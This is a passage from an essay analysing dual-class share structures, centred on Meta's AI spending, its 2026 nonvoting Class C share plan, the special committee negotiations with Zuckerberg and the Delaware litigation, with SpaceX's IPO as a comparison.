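Without a rule to rely on, CII has tried to persuade companies before they list. It keeps a public list of directors who approved dual-class structures before an IPO, so its members can consider voting against those directors. In 2022, it helped found the Investor Coalition for Equal Votes, which lobbies companies preparing to go public, their advisers and policymakers.

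Before SpaceX's IPO in June 2026, Musk had 85.1% of the votes, and the charter set no time limit on unequal voting. Holders of the ten-vote shares could elect 51% of the board for as long as one such share existed. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold enough stock. On June 9, CII and 16 of its members asked SpaceX to adopt equal voting, or at least a seven-year sunset. SpaceX had agreed to neither when it began trading on June 12.

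Index providers then had to decide how quickly to admit SpaceX. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) refused to relax its rules for very large companies. To join the S&P 500, a company must have traded for 12 months, be profitable and have at least 10% of its shares available to the public. Chauhan and Cherian reported that SpaceX met none of these conditions. Because the conditions don't concern voting rights, SpaceX's share structure will not keep it out once it meets them. The 2017 rule would have excluded it for as long as it had two classes of stock.

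FTSE Russell made it easier for companies to join its US indexes. According to the results of its *Market Consultation* (2026), very large companies could join after five trading days. FTSE Russell kept its rule that public shareholders must hold at least 5% of the votes, but gave companies 12 months to comply if they fell short because of lock-ups, which temporarily prevent early investors and insiders from selling.

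Four state and city officials responsible for public pension money objected in their *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell* (2026), warning of a "race to the bottom" among index providers. They also asked how FTSE Russell could expect a company to pass the 5% test if control like Musk's kept the public below that level even after the lock-ups ended. According to William Blair, an investment firm, FTSE Russell expected SpaceX to pass within the 12 months. This was at least possible because other holders had about 15% of the votes before the IPO. FTSE Russell announced that SpaceX would join its indexes after the market closed on June 26.

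Investors who could choose whether to buy did little to limit founder control either. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, reportedly placed a $5 billion order for SpaceX shares, according to *SpaceX IPO* (2026), and the shares rose 19% on their first day. A large group of investors might have won a sunset clause by refusing to buy, but each had reason to fear that others would buy instead and make the profit.

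### Why the campaign did not reach Meta

The listing petitions and S&P's index rule would not have affected Meta, because they applied only to newcomers. The 2022 House draft also exempted existing public companies. FTSE Russell's rule eventually covered existing index members, but Meta easily meets it because shareholders other than Zuckerberg hold about 39% of the votes.

Exempting established companies had practical advantages. Index providers want to avoid sudden changes that make their clients trade heavily, and removing Facebook and Google would have forced index funds to sell very large holdings. A rule for newcomers is also easier to defend because it leaves founders' existing rights alone. But the exemption meant the campaign offered nothing to shareholders of the companies where founder control had lasted longest.

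In June 2026, pension funds and other investors formed a working group to write guidance on how dual-class companies should report outside shareholders' votes separately, according to Professional Pensions' *Pension schemes form working group to tackle dual-class share disclosure* (2026). If Meta followed such guidance, investors would no longer need to estimate how Class A holders voted, but Zuckerberg's votes would still decide the result.

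## Meta's AI spending and the 2026 plan for nonvoting shares

Zuckerberg wants Meta to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. In 2025 he recruited a new research group for this work at very high pay and began building much larger data centers. Meta's capital expenditure was about $72 billion that year. Gerut reports that in October 2026 the company forecast $135 billion to $140 billion for 2026.

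Meta's advertising business no longer covers all of this spending. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, but capital expenditure reached $34.9 billion, or 54% of revenue. A year earlier, capital expenditure was $19.37 billion on revenue of $51.24 billion, or 38% (Meta, 2025). Free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that management told directors in May that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars in outside funding over the next several years, possibly starting that fall.

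### Does founder control explain the spending?

Investors, plaintiffs and commentators have all applied the case against founder control to Meta's AI program. The 2026 proposal for equal voting, as reproduced by PRI, attributes a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025 to alarm about AI spending. The shares dropped 11% the day after Meta raised its spending forecasts. But Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its forecast the same evening as Meta and its shares rose, although its founders also hold a majority of the votes. Investors seem to have doubted that Meta's spending would pay off, which is a narrower complaint than one about control.

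Companies without a controlling shareholder are spending heavily too. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $35 billion, or 45% of its revenue, and Amazon's was about $34 billion, or 19%. Both companies give every share one vote, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns less than a tenth of the stock. So a board that shareholders could replace might also have approved a very large AI program at Meta.

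The comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft and Amazon rent much of their computing capacity to other companies and can still do so if their own AI products disappoint. Meta earned almost all of its 2025 revenue from advertising, so its spending has to pay off mainly through better advertising and products that are still new. *Meta遇法律訴訟 暫停發行新股票* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, says that Meta's AI agent, Muse, had become popular by September 2026. That is an early sign of success, but nobody can yet say whether the returns will justify the cost.

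Zuckerberg also has a lot to lose. If Meta wasted all of its 2026 capital expenditure, he would bear nearly $19 billion of the loss through his 13.4% stake. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that he might still accept a bad bet if he valued the project for other reasons, such as his legacy. The spending figures can't show whether he does.

### The metaverse episode

Defenders of Zuckerberg can point out that he has changed course before without a shareholder vote forcing him to. In 2021 he renamed the company after the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. The division building it lost $13.7 billion in 2022. Meta's shares fell by about 64% that year, and they dropped nearly 25% in one day in October after the company forecast still higher spending. The investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%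 and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year.

Two weeks later, Meta laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. In March 2023 it announced another 10,000 job cuts and lowered its forecast for that year's capital spending. The share price nearly tripled in 2023. A falling share price can evidently influence a founder nobody can fire, since most of his wealth is in the stock and Meta pays employees partly in shares.

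But Zuckerberg decided what to cut, and he didn't cut the metaverse division much. Its losses rose to $16.1 billion in 2023, more than three times what Altimeter had wanted Meta to spend. He responded differently when the share price fell in October 2025, roughly doubling Meta's annual capital expenditure.

In 2022, Meta could pay for the metaverse from its own cash. If it now needs outside money for AI, new investors can refuse to provide it or demand better terms, which gives the market some influence over the AI program that outside shareholders' votes do not. That influence would be strongest if Zuckerberg had to offer investors votes in exchange for their money, but Meta's plan for nonvoting shares would let him raise money without doing so.

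### A vote on AI oversight

Most Meta shareholders have not voted for more scrutiny of AI specifically. At the May 2026 meeting, one proposal asked for a report on how Meta oversees the use of data in AI. Only about a third of the Class A votes appear to have supported it, compared with 85% for equal voting. As for the other proposals, this estimate comes from subtracting the Class B votes from the results Meta filed.

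The proposal concerned data, so an investor could vote against it and still think Meta was spending too much. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside shareholders are in revolt over AI. They want the power to overrule Zuckerberg more consistently than they want any particular change in what he does.

### What the Class C plan would do

In October 2026, Meta's board approved a dividend of one nonvoting Class C share for every Class A or Class B share. The company could then sell more Class C shares to pay for data centers, or use them to pay employees and buy other companies, without reducing anyone's voting power.

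Suppose Meta raised $300 billion by selling shares at $580.60 each, the baseline price in its agreement with Zuckerberg. Selling Class A shares would reduce his share of the votes to about 56%, while selling Class C shares would leave it near 61%. His share of the equity would fall to about 11% either way.

Zuckerberg would therefore keep his majority even if Meta raised the money with ordinary voting shares. Gerut reports that Meta, in its own filing, estimates it could raise about $700 billion in equity before he lost that majority. The estimate matches the voting arithmetic, since 1.2 billion new Class A shares at the baseline price would raise just under $700 billion. Nonvoting Class C shares would mainly protect his margin above 50%.

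That margin mattered more while Zuckerberg expected to pay a wealth tax. Proposition 40, a California ballot measure, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. *Zuckerberg would be 'paying to serve' under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, selling enough stock to pay the tax could have cut his share of the votes to about 53%. Meta could then have sold only about $170 billion of Class A shares before he lost his majority, which might not have been enough for the program that management had forecast.

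Meta and Zuckerberg signed a "Founder Alignment Agreement" that limits how he can sell his own Class C shares. He can sell 20% of them immediately. The other 80% are "stapled" to his voting stock: for each one he sells, he must also sell a voting share or convert a ten-vote share into a one-vote share. For every quarter in which he works full-time as an executive or executive chair, the agreement releases another 2.5% of the original total from this requirement. After 32 such quarters, or eight years, no stapled shares from this dividend would remain. The agreement sets no end date for his extra votes.

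The table shows how far he could reduce his stake, assuming Meta issued no other shares. The last column applies Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality.

| Zuckerberg's position | Share of equity | Share of votes | Loss to Meta he could accept per $1 of private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 13.4% | 61% | $7.50 |
| After selling the first 20% of his Class C shares | 12.1% | 61% | $8.30 |
| After eight years, having sold all of them | 6.7% | 61% | $15 |
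| Having also sold Class B shares down to a bare majority | 4.5% | just over 50% | $22 |

Further dividends could widen the gap. Shareholders would receive more Class C shares each time Meta's share price doubled from the baseline, if returns averaged at least 10% a year. All shareholders would gain from such growth, but Zuckerberg would also get more stock that he could eventually sell without giving up votes.

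### How Zuckerberg and the committee reached a deal

Three directors negotiated for the company: Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director; Charlie Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, the chief executive of DoorDash. Xu disclosed that he was a friend of Zuckerberg but said this would not affect his judgment. The committee met 33 times in eight months.

Rijo reports that Zuckerberg told the committee he would not support a large equity sale that reduced his voting power. This is the most direct evidence in the case that he values control for its own sake, because he was prepared to obstruct financing that management thought the company would need. He would have kept a majority after the kind of sale the company was considering, so he was defending more votes than he needed to run the company, though he may sincerely believe that the AI program requires his control.

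The tax complicated the talks. On July 8 Zuckerberg told Kimmitt that it might force him to sell shares and that he had taken a salary of $1 since 2013. In early August his lawyers asked for a pay package like those other founders had recently received. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share. With no limits on sales, that would have let him keep a majority of the votes while owning about 0.4% of the equity. The committee called the request "excessive" and offered a dividend just large enough to cover the tax, payable only if the measure passed.

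Libbey writes that the committee also asked for terms that would eventually end Zuckerberg's special voting power, but he refused. At one point the committee's members discussed resigning. At a board dinner on September 9, Zuckerberg announced that he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale on September 13. The two sides agreed on terms on September 14. He promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads the company, unless unforeseen circumstances prevent it.

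The committee reduced the initial dividend from 20 shares to one and tied most of Zuckerberg's new shares to his votes for several years. But it could not get a sunset, even though Zuckerberg wanted the plan and the committee could have withheld its approval. Existing shareholders have much less to bargain with, so they are unlikely to persuade him to accept one.

California voters rejected the tax in November. The committee's earlier offer would have lapsed then, but the final agreement doesn't depend on the tax, so Zuckerberg kept his new rights to sell.

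### Meta's defense and the lawsuits

Meta argues that it should raise money before its rivals use up what investors are willing to provide. In the information statement Rijo quotes, the committee cited fundraising by Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. It acknowledged Meta had enough capital for its current needs but thought it prudent to act early. A large dividend would also create an active market in the new shares, which should reduce any discount when Meta sells more of them.

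Meta also presents the arrangement as a good deal for shareholders. It says Zuckerberg's stake aligns his interests with theirs well enough that he needs no salary or stock awards, which saves the company the expense. It argues that without the new shares, a wealth tax would have left him "paying to serve". The alignment argument is in some tension with an agreement that lets him sell half of that stake, though he would sell only gradually and might not sell at all.

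Shareholders began suing within a week. On October 27, two pension and benefit funds of the Steamfitters Local 449 union and two individual investors filed a class action in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms. They estimate Zuckerberg could sell about $23.8 billion of stock immediately. They also question the committee's independence, noting that Xu gave at least $2 million to a political committee that opposed the tax.

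The plaintiffs say Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to block new voting shares and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty because the tax would have applied to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so moving in September would not have spared him. But having its chief executive move away from headquarters could still have hurt Meta, so the directors may have had a reason to take the threat seriously.

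The lawsuits have delayed the plan. In early November the court scheduled an injunction hearing for January and refused Meta's request for a full trial before the new charter was due to take effect, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Meta then agreed in a court filing not to issue any Class C shares during the litigation. Scott (2026) reports in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta (NASDAQ: META) Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* that the court has combined ten lawsuits into one case, with a trial in April 2027. Meta says it will defend itself vigorously.

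Dobler (2026) reports in *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* that the charter will still change on January 19. The change will authorize Class C shares, but nobody will own any. Meanwhile, Meta can borrow money or sell Class A shares. Sing Tao reported that the company made a record-breaking debut in the European bond market in November.

### Delaware's 2025 rules and the Cloudflare case

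In 2025, Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to defend transactions like this one. Previously, judges generally deferred to the board only if the deal was approved by both an independent committee and a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. Under the new law, either approval is enough for most transactions, but a buyout that takes a company private still requires both. The committee must have the power to negotiate and to reject the deal, and its members must act in good faith and without gross negligence. The law also presumes that directors of listed companies are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules.

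Delaware was trying to keep companies from reincorporating elsewhere. Former judges who now work at law firms linked to Musk and Zuckerberg helped draft the changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*, and Meta had considered leaving the state.

The new law helps explain why Meta did not ask its outside shareholders to approve the Class C plan. Most of them opposed similar shares in 2016 and would probably have opposed these too. A committee's approval now provides the same legal protection without the risk that outside shareholders will reject the plan.

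That protection has limits. In October 2026, the Court of Chancery blocked a plan that would have let Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, the founders of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, sell billions of dollars of stock and keep voting control. Cloudflare had defended the plan as a fair way to keep them engaged, according to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the court saw a reasonable chance that shareholders would prove the special committee had acted to appease the founders.

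The plaintiffs in the Meta case make a similar accusation. Meta can reply that its committee refused Zuckerberg's first demand, considered resigning and won real limits on his sales. The plaintiffs can cite the same history as evidence of pressure, particularly the agreement that came five days after he told the board he would list his house. The outcome may depend on whether the judge thinks the directors believed they were free to say no.

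Cloudflare's appeal could also change the law before Meta's trial. Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) reported on November 19 that Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, who issued the injunction, had allowed the company to seek immediate review, and that it had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan. If the Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling, Meta's position would probably improve. Outside the company, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) also criticize the Court of Chancery in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, and think the problem goes beyond this one ruling.

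### When a sunset would have ended Zuckerberg's control

Facebook went public in May 2012. The seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors favors would have expired in May 2019, before the metaverse and AI programs. Bebchuk and Kastiel's ten-year version would have expired in May 2022, while Meta's shares were falling and a few months before the layoffs. Their fifteen-year version would expire in May 2027, about a month after the trial over the Class C shares is due to begin.

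If shareholders had granted a seven-year extension in 2019, it would have expired in May 2026. Under the Council's proposed rule, a further extension would have needed a majority of all outstanding Class A shares. At that month's annual meeting, holders of only about 10% of those shares voted against equal voting. Some investors might vote differently in a binding vote, especially if they feared that Zuckerberg would leave, but he would have had to win over a great many of them.

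A vote in May 2027 would come while Meta was still building many of its data centers. Shareholders would have little evidence of what the AI program will earn, so they would have to judge Zuckerberg largely on his record, including the metaverse losses and the recovery that followed his cuts.
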